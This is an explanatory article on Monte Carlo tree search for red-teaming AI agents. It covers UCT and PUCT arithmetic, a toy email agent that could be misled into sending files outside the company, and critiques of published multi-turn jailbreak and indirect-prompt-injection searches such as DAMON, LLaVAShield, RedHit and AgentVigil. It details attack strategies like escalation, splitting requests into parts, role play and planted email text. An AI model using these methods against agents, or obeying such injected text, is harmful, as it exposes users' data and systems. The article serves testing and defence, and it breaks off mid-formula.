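# Monte Carlo tree search for testing AI agents against multi-turn attacks, and the limits set by search budgets

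## How Monte Carlo tree search works and why testers use it on AI agents

Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) is a planning method for choosing a sequence of moves when there are too many sequences to check them all. It builds a tree of possible moves by repeatedly playing a sequence to the end and recording the result for every move in it. When choosing the next sequence, it favours moves that have done well and moves it has rarely tried. "Monte Carlo" refers to methods that estimate a quantity by random sampling.

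The method comes from programs that play Go, a board game with about 250 legal moves per position and about 150 moves per game. *Efficient Selectivity and Backup Operators in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Coulom, 2006) described Crazy Stone, a program that grew its tree one random game at a time and won the gold medal for Go on the small 9×9 board at the 11th Computer Olympiad. In the same year, *Bandit Based Monte-Carlo Planning* (Kocsis and Szepesvári, 2006) introduced UCT, which became the standard rule for picking the next move to try. A decade later, *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) reported that Google DeepMind's AlphaGo, which combined tree search with neural networks, had beaten the European champion Fan Hui by five games to none.

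An exchange with an AI agent also has moves and an outcome. The moves are the tester's inputs, and the outcome is whether the agent does something it should not.

### A toy agent and two ways to attack it

An AI assistant might work for one employee of a company, where it reads her email, answers her questions and can send files from her folder. Her employer has given it one rule, which is never to send a file to an address outside the company. A tester, with the employer's permission, wants to know whether anyone could mislead the assistant into breaking that rule. The assistant is the *target agent*, the whole system under test, which consists of the language model and its tools, instructions and memory.

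A search needs hundreds of messages, so rather than the tester writing each one by hand, a second language model, the *attacker model*, proposes the next input. A *judge*, which may be another model or an ordinary program, scores how far the target agent has gone towards the unwanted behaviour, here from 0 (no movement) to 1 (a file has left the company). For the toy agent, a program can check for a score of 1 by reading the log of outgoing mail. Lower scores are harder to assign. For example, an agent that attaches the file and then asks for confirmation could score 0.5 or 0.9, depending on the judge.

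Testers usually report the *attack success rate* (ASR), the share of test cases in which the target agent carries out the attacker's goal. If a tester sets up 20 cases, each with a different file, and the agent sends the file out in 3, the ASR is 15%. The figure depends heavily on what counts as a case. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey, points out that multi-turn benchmarks use different denominators. One records the earliest reply at which the accumulated dialogue enables harm, while another builds attack sequences around realistic tool use. These two benchmarks could therefore give the same ASR for agents that pose different risks.

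An attacker can type to the toy agent as its user, or use *indirect prompt injection*, which means planting text in something the agent will read, such as an incoming email, without ever talking to the agent. The employee then makes an honest request, perhaps for a summary of her inbox, and the agent reads the planted text while it works. The type of attack changes what counts as a move in the search. A move in a conversation is the attacker's next message, while a move in an injection is a new version of the planted text, and the attacker may get no chance to respond to what the agent does with it.

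### What a fixed list of prompts misses

The simplest robustness test uses a fixed list of prompts. The tester sends each of several hundred prompts to the agent in a fresh session and counts the failures. This test needs few resources, anyone can repeat it, and it is a sensible way to compare two versions of the same agent. However, it only tests how the agent responds to the first message in a conversation. The toy agent might refuse a blunt request for a file every time, but still send the file on the fourth turn of a conversation if the first three turns made the request look routine.

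Several recent benchmarks look for failures of this sort. *BLINDSPOT* (2026) tests tool-using agents over long tasks and captures failures that may emerge only after several seemingly safe turns. Its results show that short tests can underestimate these delayed failures. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) reports a similar finding from work on HAICosystem, a framework that simulates users, agents and tools over many turns. That work found that single-turn tests can substantially underestimate risk. According to *Reassembling Distributed Risk* (2026), harmful intent may become apparent only when earlier requests and tool actions are considered together, so a check that looks at each step alone can pass every step. *Boiling the Frog* (2026) also applies "multi-turn" to multi-step agent trajectories, so the term doesn't require a long chat. The toy agent, for example, may well take ten tool steps on a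 single request.

None of this gives a general figure for how much a list misses, which will depend on the agent and on the list. But a longer list is a poor remedy. If the attacker model offers five candidate messages per turn and a conversation lasts six turns, there are 5⁶, or 15,625, possible sequences of messages, before counting the different replies that the agent might give to each one. Most of those sequences are probably hopeless from an early turn, but it is difficult to know which. Kocsis and Szepesvári use this sort of arithmetic to motivate selective search. A planner that can rule out half of the moves at every level halves its work at each level, a 64-fold reduction over six turns.

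### One cycle of the search

MCTS repeats a cycle of four phases until the search budget runs out. For the toy agent, each *node* of the tree is the conversation up to that point, the root is the empty conversation, and each branch is a message the tester could send next. A, B and C are three opening messages.

The cycle begins with *selection*. Starting at the root, the program moves down the tree, and at each node it takes the branch with the best combination of past results and novelty. It stops at the first node with untried moves. Suppose it has gone down branch B.

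The next phase is *expansion*. The attacker model writes a new message to follow B, the target agent replies, and the conversation, now one exchange longer, becomes a new node. In a board game, this phase takes an unplayed move from the list of legal moves. *GLIDE* (2026) describes expansion with language models as sampling new text from a model and adding the resulting state to the tree.

In the *simulation* phase, the program runs a *rollout*, continuing the conversation from the new node without adding the later turns to the tree. The attacker model and the target agent take turns until a file leaves the company or the conversation reaches its turn limit, and the judge scores the ending. Rollouts can use a simulated user in place of a real one, as in *From Myopic Selection to Long-Horizon Awareness* (2026), which uses MCTS to decide which of several language models should answer each turn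 of a dialogue.

In *backpropagation*, the program then updates every node on the path back to the root, adding one to its visit count and including the new score in its average. If B had four visits averaging 0.25, and this rollout ended with a sent file and a score of 1, B now has five visits and an average of (4 × 0.25 + 1) / 5 = 0.4. The program then returns to the root and selects again.

*COMPASS* (2026) applies the same cycle to red teaming, which means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses. Its search starts from a red-teaming query to a search agent, which looks up information to answer questions. Each simulation generates a complete run with a label between 0 and 1 for the attack's success, and the algorithm passes that label back to every ancestor node. *COMPASS* uses the tree to gather material for safety training, but a tester could use the same tree to look for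 failures.

Coulom's Go program, Crazy Stone, gave weak-looking moves fewer simulations but never let their chance of being tried fall to zero. Coulom explains that a move can look bad in the first random games and turn out to be strong once the search has found the right follow-up, so cutting it for good is dangerous. In a multi-turn attack, an opening that achieves nothing for three turns and succeeds on the fourth is the same kind of move, and a fixed list cannot find it.

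Backpropagation can combine scores by averaging them or by keeping only the best one. Averaging understates a good node because it includes the results of every poor continuation the search tried beneath it. Keeping the best score tends to overstate a node, since with few trials the best-scoring move is often just the luckiest. Coulom measured both errors on positions from 9×9 Go. After 128 simulations, the average understated a position by about 3 points of game score, and the maximum overstated it by 37. By 262,144 simulations, both errors were below one point. In *When LLM Meets Tree Search*, a survey of tree search with language models, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recommend the maximum where a program can verify success with a yes or no, and the average where results vary a lot. Both conditions apply to the toy agent, because the mail log is a reliable check but the agent's behaviour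 differs from run to run. For a small search, the average looks like the safer default, and the tester can store every successful transcript separately so that averaging never hides one.

### UCT and a worked choice

The selection phase needs a rule. UCT, short for "upper confidence bounds applied to trees", gives each move $a$ the score

$$\text{UCT}(a) = \bar{Q}(a) + c\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{n_a}}$$

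and takes the move with the highest. Here $\bar{Q}(a)$ is the move's average result, $n_a$ is the number of times the search has tried it, $N$ is the number of visits to the node above, and $c$ is the exploration constant. *SYMPHONY* (2026) gives the rule in this form for language-model agents. The second term is a bonus for uncertainty: it shrinks as the search tries a move and grows slowly while the search tries others.

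Suppose that the search has now made 16 visits to the root, spread over the three openings, and that $c$ is 1.4.

| Opening | Visits | Average | Bonus | UCT score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0.6 | 0.74 | 1.34 |
| B | 5 | 0.4 | 1.04 | 1.44 |
| C | 1 | 0.0 | 2.33 | 2.33 |

The search picks C, the opening with the worst record, because one failure is very little evidence. If C fails again, its score drops to 1.67, which is still the highest. A third failure lowers it to 1.37, below B's 1.46, so the search switches to B after three trials of C in all. C will get more trials later because its bonus keeps rising slowly.

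With a constant of 0.3 instead of 1.4, the three scores would be 0.76, 0.62 and 0.50, and the search would stay with A. The value 1.4 is close to the square root of 2, the constant used for results between 0 and 1 in the bandit rule that Kocsis and Szepesvári adapted to trees. A bandit problem is the choice between slot machines with unknown payouts. They proved that the chance of ending with the wrong move at the root goes to zero as the number of trials grows. In their tests on artificial game trees, the number of trials that UCT needed grew roughly with the square root of the number of possible lines. That is far fewer trials than checking every line would take, though those trees had a fixed set of moves and no element of chance.

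The formula divides by zero for an untried move, because $n_a = 0$. To avoid this, programs either try every move once before they apply the rule or add 1 to each count. *Variance-Aware Prior-Based Tree Policies for Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Weichart, 2025) adds 1. In the example, this changes the scores to 1.30, 1.35 and 1.65, and C's is still the highest.

### What the prior adds in PUCT

UCT treats all untried moves as equally promising. With 250 legal moves, or with an attacker model that can write any sentence at all, a search that tries everything once may never get past the first level. PUCT, the variant that AlphaGo used, brings in a guess made before any trial:

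$$\text{PUCT}(a) = \bar{Q}(a) + c\,P(a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1+n_a}$$

The new term $P(a)$ is the *prior*, the probability that another source assigns to the move. In AlphaGo it came from a neural network trained to predict the moves of human experts. According to Silver and colleagues, the rule tends to select moves with a high prior and few visits early in a search, and moves with good results in the long run.

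In the example with three openings, with $c$ still at 1.4, equal priors of one third give A, B and C scores of 0.77, 0.71 and 0.93, so the search again picks C. If the priors are instead 0.3 for A, 0.6 for B and 0.1 for C, the scores become 0.75, 0.96 and 0.28, and the search picks B. With these priors, if A keeps averaging 0.6, C cannot get another trial until the root has had more than 70 visits.

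A prior might come from the attacker model's own ranking of its candidates or from records of earlier tests. A good prior saves many wasted conversations, but one learned from known attacks will also steer the search towards known attacks, and a tester is often looking for ones that nobody has seen. The formula also has less theoretical support than UCT. Weichart notes that its designers are generally thought to have found it by experiment, and that other researchers justified it only afterwards. It has still worked well in games, where it became the standard rule.

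### What changes when the opponent is a language agent

A conversation has no fixed list of legal moves like the one in Go, so the attacker model samples a handful of candidate messages, and the search treats those as its moves. A message that the model never writes goes untested, however large the budget. The convergence proof for UCT covers a finite set of moves, so here it applies at best to the candidates. Kocsis and Szepesvári also point out that if the search rarely returns to the same state, it does no better than plain random sampling, because it has no statistics to reuse. This happens when the attacker model writes new text on every visit.

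The agent's replies are also random, so it can refuse a message once and comply with the same message later. Most work on tree search with language models avoids this difficulty because it plans chains of reasoning, where each step leads to exactly one next state, as Wei and colleagues note. *Value Probes* (2026) instead models a red-team audit as a Markov decision process, a standard framework for choices with uncertain results. The state is the conversation so far, the action is the next user turn, the target model's reply is a random transition, and the judge assigns a reward between 0 and 1. Because replies are random, a single success shows that the failure can happen but is little evidence of how often it does.

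A search also has to return to earlier nodes. Conventional MCTS needs a model of the environment that it can reset. *Task-Aware LLM Council with Adaptive Decision Pathways for Decision Support* (2026) observes that in language settings, the interaction history holds the state, so a tester can often return to a node by replaying the transcript. But if the toy agent sent an email or moved a file in the abandoned branch, the tester also has to restore the mailbox or the folder.

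Scoring an attack is more subjective than scoring a game of Go, where the rules determine the winner. Two reasonable judges can disagree about a half-finished attack, and the search will exploit whichever judge it is given. Wei and colleagues warn that when a scorer correlates only weakly with real success, search over-exploits the scorer's errors, and extra rollouts can make results worse. In a robustness test, the search would then produce more and more conversations that the judge rates as near-breaches, even though the agent was never close to sending anything.

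Finally, each step takes several model calls. Pachi, a Go program that AlphaGo's makers used as a benchmark, ran 100,000 simulations per move, while Wei and colleagues list 20 to 50 rollouts as typical for autonomous agents. The 16 visits in the worked example would use up about a third to four-fifths of that smaller budget.

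## Planning a conversation with the target as a tree

To run this search on real conversations, a tester must decide what a node stores, which messages count as moves, how to handle the target agent's randomness and when to collect the judge's score. Published attack searches differ on all of these points, so a success rate is hard to interpret without knowing these choices.

### The conversation as a Markov decision process

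*Value Probes* treats a red-team audit as a Markov decision process. Moss (2024) had already framed attacks on language models this way in *Kov*. The framework is easy to write out for conversations.

After $t$ turns, the state is the transcript $h_t = (m_1, r_1, \dots, m_t, r_t)$, where each $m$ is a message from the tester and each $r$ a reply from the target agent. The agent's reply to the next message is a random draw from a distribution $p(r \mid h, m)$ that the tester cannot see. The conversation ends at a turn limit $L$, or earlier if the judge's score passes a threshold, and the reward is the judge's score at that point. Conversations are short, so there is no need for a discount factor, which would make later rewards count for less. The value of a message and the value of a transcript are then

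$$Q(h,m)=\sum_{r} p(r\mid h,m)\,V(h,m,r), \qquad V(h)=\max_{m} Q(h,m)$$

where $V$ of a finished conversation is simply the judge's score. The tester picks the message, so the formula takes the maximum over messages. Nobody picks the reply, so it takes the average over replies. Most of the trouble with random replies comes from a search that handles a reply as if the tester had chosen it.

"Markov" means that the state must contain everything the next reply depends on. For a plain chat model, that is the whole transcript, not only the latest message. In *DAMON*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) resent messages that their search had found under three conditions: after the original conversation, after an unrelated one, and with no preceding conversation. The success rate dropped substantially with no preceding conversation, and even an unrelated one could raise it. For the toy agent, the state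 also includes the mailbox, the folder and any notes it keeps between sessions.

The tree also makes it easier to compare individual messages. If two separate conversations differ at every turn and only one succeeds, the tester can't tell which turn made the difference. *Tree-based Dialogue Reinforced Policy Optimization for Red-Teaming Attacks* (2025) trains an attacker model by reinforcement learning and, for this reason, branches the training conversations to compare several next messages after the same dialogue.

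### When one stored reply misleads the search

The simplest tree stores the agent's first reply to each message and continues from that reply on every later visit. Suppose the tester sends the toy agent an opening message M, and the agent's reply is sometimes open and sometimes guarded. The tester can then send either of two follow-ups, X or Y.

| Reply to M | Chance of this reply | X succeeds | Y succeeds |
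|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 40% | 80% | 20% |
| Guarded | 60% | 0% | 30% |

A tester who reads the reply and then picks the better follow-up succeeds 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 50% of the time. A tree that stores only one reply values M at 80% if it stored the open reply and at 30% if it stored the guarded one. More visits only bring the estimate closer to that wrong figure, because they all continue from the same reply. If a rival opening reliably succeeds 45% of the time, the search discards M, the better opening, in the 60% of runs where it stored the guarded reply.

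A second error raises the reported success rate. A search that stops at its first success needs only one line of conversation to succeed by chance. If it tries up to 30 independent lines and each works 5% of the time, it finds a success in 79% of test cases.

One remedy is to resample the reply by sending the same message several times from the same node and averaging the scores. This works well for the last message of a conversation, where only the score matters. It takes a fair number of repeats, though, because a message that works 30% of the time still fails six times in a row about 12% of the time. In the middle of a conversation, resampling leaves the tester with several different replies and no rule for choosing which one to continue.

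Chance nodes supply that rule. After each message, the tree has an extra node for the draw, with one child per reply. The message's value is the average of those children's values, weighted by how often each reply comes up. In the example, this converges on the correct 50%. With free text, almost every reply is new, so each visit would add a child that is visited only once, and the search has to group replies. RedTreez, the attack planner in *RedTWIZ* (2025), does something close to this by classifying each reply and using the class to choose the next branch. It uses the same outcome labels for different attack goals and passes success rates up the tree. Branching on reply classes makes the tree wider. With five candidate messages and three reply classes, six turns allow about 11.4 million paths, against 15,625 for the messages alone. The classes can also be too coarse, if two replies with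 the same label call for different follow-ups.

The tester can also plan a fixed sequence of turns in advance. A node is then a list of messages without replies, and each visit replays the list from the start and averages the results over the agent's replies. The tree stays narrow, and the averages are fair estimates of how well the script works, but the script can't adapt to the replies. Opening with M succeeds 32% of the time when followed by X and 26% when followed by Y, so the search picks the rival opening, which succeeds 45% of the time, even though an attacker who reads the replies does better with M. Fixed sequences suit attackers who can't see the replies, as with much indirect prompt injection, but they understate the risk from an attacker who is chatting with the agent.

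Some researchers avoid the problem by removing the randomness. In *LLaVAShield*, Huang, Peng and colleagues (2025) set the target's temperature to 0, which makes a model pick its most likely next word every time. One stored reply is then nearly enough, but the results describe the agent at temperature 0, and users may encounter it at another setting. Some models also don't allow this change. Huang and colleagues report, for a different experiment, that GPT-5-mini's interface fixes its temperature at 1. GPT-5-mini is also a target in their search, so its replies there were probably still random.

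Moss stored one reply per move during the search and then ran the best result ten more times. With a small budget, the best compromise is probably to search with single replies, accept that the tree's averages are rough, and use some of the remaining budget to replay the conversations that succeeded.

### One search cycle in LLaVAShield

Huang and colleagues built their search to collect training data for a moderation model meant to spot unsafe conversations with vision-language models, which accept images as well as text. Their attacker model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, can attach images to its messages and uses four kinds of move: gradual escalation, reversal of the stated purpose, splitting a request into parts, and role play. After each reply from the target, a judge model, GPT-4o, gives a score from 1 to 5 for how harmful the target's replies are and how far they have gone towards the attacker's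 goal. The judge is not given the attacker's messages.

Each cycle starts at the root and moves down to a node that has room for another child. At each step it takes the child $u$ of the current node $v$ with the highest value of

$$(1-\beta)\frac{Q(u)}{N(u)}+\beta\,\hat{B}(u)+a\,P(u)\frac{\sqrt{N(v)}}{1+N(u)}$$

Here $Q(u)$ is the sum of the rewards, so the first term is the average result. $\hat{B}(u)$ is the best score anywhere below $u$. The rule therefore blends the average with the maximum, and $\beta$ sets the mix. The third term is the PUCT bonus, but the prior $P$ is the judge's score for the first exchange at $u$, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, rather than a guess made before any trial, as in AlphaGo.

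The drawback of this change is that a harmless opening usually gets no bonus. The reply is usually harmless too, so it scores 1, which rescales to a prior of 0. The bonus then stays at 0 however long the search goes without visiting the node, and the search returns to the opening only if its rollouts score well enough. Coulom's Go program avoided this kind of permanent neglect.

Suppose selection stops at a two-turn conversation with the toy agent. For expansion, the attacker model writes a third message, the agent replies, and the judge gives a score, say 2. If the agent refuses, the attacker model may rewrite the message up to three times, and the refused attempts are left out of the agent's history, so the attacker can in effect undo a mistake. This is realistic for someone with API access to a model, but less so for a user of an agent that keeps refused requests in its history.

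The rollout continues from the new node for up to $k$ more turns, with the same attacker model and the real target. With $k = 1$, there is one more exchange. If it scores 4, the reward is

$$z=\frac{s-1}{4}=\frac{4-1}{4}=0.75$$

Only the last score counts, so the 2 from the third turn affects the search only through the prior. In backpropagation, the new node and every node above it add 0.75 to their total and 1 to their visit count, and raise their record of the best score if 4 beats it. The search doesn't keep the rollout's exchange as a node. (Anyone who reimplements this should follow the paper's prose. Its printed pseudocode compares $k$ with the turn number of the whole conversation, and at $k = 1$ that would skip the rollout.)

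In their main test, Huang and colleagues allowed 30 cycles per goal, ten turns per conversation and two children per node. This requires about 60 replies from the target if it never refuses, and up to 240 if it always does. The search stops early when a conversation gets the top score. There is also a time limit, but the paper doesn't give its length, and its list of settings omits $a$ and $\beta$.

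Ten turns overstates how deeply the search explores the tree. With two children per node, 30 expansions are just enough to fill four levels (2 + 4 + 8 + 16), so a search that reaches turn ten has left most other branches unexplored. The search also tries only two opening messages per goal. The 756 unsafe conversations that the team kept for its dataset average just under four turns, and the judge's scores rose with each turn up to about the sixth and then fluctuated.

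The test covered 60 harmful goals and seven models from 2024 and 2025. Success rates ranged from 51.67% for GPT-5-Mini to 100% for Qwen2.5-VL-72B, with 73.77% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 98.21% for GPT-4o. The last two figures can't come from 60 goals, since 73.77% is 45 out of 61 and 98.21% is 55 out of 56. The paper doesn't explain the discrepancy. It treats the top score as a successful attack when describing how the search stops early, but its definition of the success rate doesn't specify a score. In a separate run on GPT-4o with 60 goals, the search got the top score for 46 of them, or 77%, so the 98% may include attacks with lower scores. The order of the models may well be right, but small differences between their success rates mean little.

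### Searching over planned sequences in DAMON

In DAMON, a move is a plan for several turns. The attacker model, DeepSeek-V3, breaks a request that the target has refused into up to five smaller ones, which Zhang and colleagues call sub-instructions. It can do this by approaching the subject gradually, splitting the task into steps, or setting it in a story. The search selects which refused request to break up next.

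A node stores the exchanges that the target accepted and a queue of requests still to come. If a plan has three requests and the target accepts the first two, the node keeps those two exchanges and queues the third. When UCT selects this node, the attacker model replaces the third request with several alternative sets of smaller requests, and each set becomes the queue of a new child node. The rollout sends a child's entire queue to the real target, one request at a time, and GPT-4o scores the complete conversation from 1 to 5. The search then adds the exchanges before the next refusal to the child's history, queues the remaining requests, and updates the averages of the nodes above it.

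This is a compromise between a fixed sequence and a fully adaptive attacker. The attacker writes each plan before the target answers and revises it only after a refusal. The target runs at a temperature of 0.8, but the search keeps only one sample of each accepted exchange, so the bias from a single stored reply applies. Zhang and colleagues set the exploration constant to 1 and describe no rescaling of the judge's score. With scores from 1 to 5, this constant makes the search considerably greedier than it would with scores from 0 to 1.

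DAMON also drops any node with an empty queue. Zhang and colleagues assume that if the target has answered every request and the judge is still not satisfied, the conversation has drifted from the goal. *Tree-based Dialogue Reinforced Policy Optimization for Red-Teaming Attacks* handles drift more directly by using a classifier to check whether a conversation is still on topic. The classifier looks safer for a tool-using agent, because DAMON's rule would drop a conversation in which a toy agent has answered every request but could be one message away from sending a file.

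DAMON runs at most ten iterations per goal, with no separate limit on depth. Each iteration seems to produce six children, since a control experiment samples six candidates, so the worst case is about 60 full conversations and 300 or more replies from the target. Zhang and colleagues report a far lower average of fewer than ten attempts per goal. They count each judged attack as one attempt, which in DAMON is a whole conversation.

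The evaluation of DAMON covered five models (Qwen2.5-7B, LLaMA2-13B, LLaMA3-8B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o) and three sets of harmful requests. Only a score of 5 counted as success. DAMON had a higher success rate than six other attack methods in 14 of the 15 combinations of model and request set. The most similar of the six is ActorAttack, which also holds multi-turn conversations but follows a predefined pattern. DAMON leads it by 20 to 46 percentage points on the 50 AdvBench requests tested. On HarmBench, DAMON's lead averages 4.5 points, though ActorAttack is ahead by half a point on GPT-4o. Human raters who checked 20 of the HarmBench cases on GPT-4o counted 17 successes for DAMON and 15 for ActorAttack.

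Two of the other baselines, PAIR and TAP, used a much weaker attacker model, Vicuna-13B, because stronger models tended to refuse when given those methods' instructions. Some of DAMON's lead over them may therefore come from DeepSeek-V3.

### Trees of rewritten prompts

*RedHit* (Sorkhpour, Yazdinejad and colleagues, 2025) applies the same four phases to a tree of single prompts rather than a conversation. Each node holds one prompt and the target's replies to it, and each move rewrites the prompt using a category such as misdirection, emotional pressure, hypothetical scenarios or conflicting instructions. A path from the root is a series of drafts, and the target sees only one draft at a time. The paper calls the method "multi-round", referring to rounds of training that train the attacker model, a compressed LLaMA3 8B, to prefer prompts that scored well over prompts that scored badly.

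This method measures reward the most carefully of the group. Garak, an open-source tool for testing language models, sends each prompt to the target several times, and its detectors check every reply for a specific unwanted string. The reward is the share of replies that contain the string, so if three of six do, the reward is 0.5. This resampling is straightforward here because no later turn depends on which reply the target gave.

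Sorkhpour and colleagues ran 100 rounds of five rollouts. They describe the depth as configurable but don't give its value or the number of rewrites per rollout. With Garak's default of five replies per prompt, the total is at least 2,500 replies from the target, far more than DAMON or LLaVAShield uses for one goal.

RedHit was tested on five small open models. It did better than Garak's own attacks on four of them, by 20.7 points on LLaMA3 (85.2% against 64.5%), 15.6 on a distilled DeepSeek-R1, and less than five each on Phi-4 and Mistral-7B. On Gemma 3 it did 12.2 points worse. These are percentages of prompts, whereas DAMON and LLaVAShield count goals. An attacker model could score 85% by finding one weakness and using rephrasings of the same attack for 85 of 100 prompts, so RedHit's rates aren't directly comparable with the others.

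*Kov* is an earlier search of this kind that works on tokens, the fragments of text that language models process. The state is a harmful request followed by a suffix of eight tokens, and a move replaces the suffix. The suffixes usually look like gibberish. Moss runs one tree search on an open model, Vicuna-7B, whose gradients show which tokens to change, and a second search that tries the suffixes on the real target. The reward is OpenAI's moderation score, averaged over eleven categories of harm. Moss chose the average so that the search wouldn't jump between objectives, but a reply with the maximum score in one category and zero in the rest gets a reward of only 0.09.

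*Kov* was appealing because it needed only ten queries to GPT-3.5. It got harmful replies on all five test requests, compared with four for GCG, the older gradient method it builds on, and three for the requests without a suffix. Moss doesn't state the search depth, and five requests are too few to separate the methods. Every method failed on the November 2023 version of GPT-4, which Moss took as a sign that newer models might resist token-level attacks. The later searches described here all use readable language.

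*MUSE* (2025) returns to multi-turn dialogue and pairs an attack, MUSE-A, with a defensive training method, MUSE-D. MUSE-A's success rates are much lower than DAMON's. It was tested on JailbreakBench and HarmBench, and its average success rate across five models was 28.6% on one benchmark and 37.8% on the other. Against GPT-4o it never exceeded 24%, while DAMON reported 84% on HarmBench. Both results come from tree searches over conversations with a model of the same name, so knowing that a test used an MCTS attack is very little help in judging how strong the test was.

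The defence results in *MUSE* are perhaps more useful to a tester. After one model was trained with MUSE-D, two other multi-turn attacks succeeded against it in 16.5% and 14.5% of cases, while MUSE-A succeeded in 47.5%. A tester who used only the first two attacks would have thought the model about three times as robust. For the other two trained models, the gap between MUSE-A and the other attacks was at most 2.5 percentage points.

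### How much of the gain comes from the tree

Each of these methods combines a tree with a capable attacker model, a set of strategies and many attempts. An ablation removes one part and measures how much worse the method performs. The table shows the comparisons that come closest to removing the tree.

| Source | What replaces the full search | Measure | Full search | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
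| Huang and colleagues | Linear search | Goals with the top score, GPT-4o, out of 60 | 46 | 28 |
| Zhang and colleagues | One round of breaking up requests | Mean success on HarmBench, five models | 86.0% | 77.2% |
| Zhang and colleagues | One strategy in place of three | Mean success on HarmBench, five models | 86.0% | 77.8% |
| Sorkhpour and colleagues | RedHit without MCTS | Success on LLaMA3 | 85.2% | 73.9% |
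| Sorkhpour and colleagues | RedHit without MCTS | Success on distilled DeepSeek-R1 | 82.3% | 69.2% |

The first row shows the largest effect but is the hardest to interpret, because Huang and colleagues don't give the linear search's budget. If it was a single conversation of up to ten turns, the tree search was allowed about six times as many exchanges. Linear search got the top score on 47% of goals. If every goal were equally hard, two independent tries would reach 72% and three would reach 85%, compared with the tree's 77%. Goals vary in difficulty, so matching the tree would take more tries than that, but they could easily fit within the tree's budget. GPT-4o was also both the target and the judge in this comparison.

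In DAMON's ablations, repeated rounds add about nine points and having several strategies adds about eight. The gain from repeated rounds ranges from 1 point on Qwen2.5-7B to 15.5 on GPT-4o, which is consistent with lookahead mattering more against a target that refuses more. However, the single-round version also makes fewer attempts, so some of the nine points may only reflect the extra tries. Neither ablation tests the selection rule, UCT. To measure its contribution, Zhang and colleagues would have had to keep the rounds and the strategies but pick the next node at random.

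RedHit is the only one of the three to report a test explicitly labelled as removing MCTS. This lowers the score by 11 to 13 points, more than removing any other component. Sorkhpour and colleagues don't describe what generates the prompts without MCTS or whether the number of queries stays the same. The tree also produces the attacker model's training examples, so removing it probably makes the training worse too. The LLaMA3 results suggest this sort of overlap, since the losses from separately removing the tree, the training and the written-out reasoning add up to 28 points, but removing all three at once lowers the score by only 17.

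In *Kov*, Moss makes the narrowest comparison by running the same suffix optimiser on Vicuna-7B with and without tree search. The version with tree search came closer to the optimiser's objective, which combines how likely the model is to begin its answer with agreement and how natural the suffix looks. The gain can be credited to the lookahead, but the attacker could read this model's gradients, and Moss did not test how many more harmful replies tree search would get from a closed model.

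## Searching over the content that a tool-using agent reads

With indirect prompt injection, the tester cannot control what the agent does after it reads the planted text. Some search methods for this setting still use trees, but most of these record choices about the planted text instead of dialogue turns.

### One choice before the run begins

In a conversation, the best plan alternates between choosing a message and averaging over the agent's possible replies. With planted text, the tester makes only one choice:

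$$\max_{x}\ \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c\in C} p(x,c)$$

Here $x$ is the text and where the tester puts it, $C$ is the set of user requests that lead the agent to read it, and $p(x,c)$ is the chance that the agent carries out the attacker's goal during request $c$. That probability covers everything the agent does after reading the text, so the search makes no decisions during a run and only chooses which text to try next, based on how earlier texts did.

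The position of the injected text matters because the agent may read it at its first step or after several steps of ordinary work. *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026) varies this position. It notes that InjecAgent, an earlier benchmark with 1,054 test cases, always puts the injection in the result of the first tool call. Such a test does not show how the agent would treat the same text later in a task.

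Planning across runs also requires many runs. Hou, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Metacognitive One-Shot Indirect Prompt Injection*, note that most adaptive attacks query the target agent repeatedly, while a realistic attacker may have only one attempt against an unknown agent. Their method, SAVOR, learns general strategies in advance and then makes one attempt. Across two benchmarks and three target models, its average success rate was 2.5 to 11.8 percentage points higher than that of the strongest earlier attack. On the two benchmarks, its success rate was 23.1 and 28.6 points higher than that of the same kind of injection without the learned strategies. An attacker with only one attempt can therefore still benefit from earlier searching if the strategies work on the new agent. A tester with a resettable copy of the agent can search as often as the budget allows, but should still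 report how well a single planted text works.

### Learning from bare success or failure

*AGENTVIGIL* (Wang, Siu and colleagues, 2025) assumes an attacker who can use the agent like any other user and try attacks on similar tasks. After each run, the attacker learns only whether the attack worked, for example by checking whether the stolen information has arrived in an inbox. *AUTODOJO* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) assumes an attacker who knows even less, who doesn't know what the user will ask and can count successes but not failures.

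A single success or failure is very weak evidence of how often a text works. If one text works 10% of the time and another works 20% of the time, both fail on their first run 72% of the time, which gives the search no basis for ranking them. Ma and colleagues therefore score each text by its number of successes over a set of user requests that all lead the agent to the same planted content. With 20 independent requests, the weaker text has about a 12% chance of never succeeding, and the stronger one about 1%.

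The score then depends on which requests the tester includes. Ma and colleagues found that attacks succeed much more often when the user leaves the choice of action to the content than when the user names the action. The employee leaves that choice to the content by telling the toy agent to deal with whatever an email asks for. A test set with only requests that name the action could therefore make an agent look safer than it would be in normal use.

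A tester who runs the agent can usually see more than an outside attacker. The toy agent might ignore the planted email, or it might open the confidential folder and then stop. The attack fails in both runs, but the second is much more useful to the tester. *VeriGrey* (Zhang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) uses the log of tool calls to detect such differences. If a text makes the agent call its tools in a new sequence, VeriGrey keeps that text for further changes even though the attack failed. On AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates workplace, banking and travel tools, VeriGrey reported "33% additional efficacy" over a method without access to the log, using GPT-4.1. Without feedback from the log, VeriGrey found clearly fewer weaknesses.

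A new sequence of tool calls may be harmless, though, and no closer to a breach. VeriGrey's feedback suits a developer who wants to find as many weaknesses as possible, but it is less suitable for estimating what an outsider could find with the same number of attempts.

### AgentVigil's tree of mutated texts

AgentVigil, released in May 2025, adapts fuzzing, a way of testing software by repeatedly altering inputs and keeping the useful ones. *GPTFUZZER* (2023) applied fuzzing to attacks on chat models and noted that recent research treated choosing which input to alter next as a tree search guided by bandit algorithms. GPTFUZZER controls the entire prompt and needs only one turn, while AgentVigil controls only some of what an agent reads during a longer task.

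The search begins with a collection of hand-picked templates, which have gaps for details such as the user's task and the attacker's goal. In each iteration, the program selects a promising text, and a small language model shortens it, expands it, rephrases it, writes something similar, or combines it with another text. The program then tries the new text on a sample of tasks, scores it, and adds it to the tree below the text or texts it came from. The score is

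$$\text{score}(x)=\frac{s_x+\kappa\,b_x}{m_x}$$

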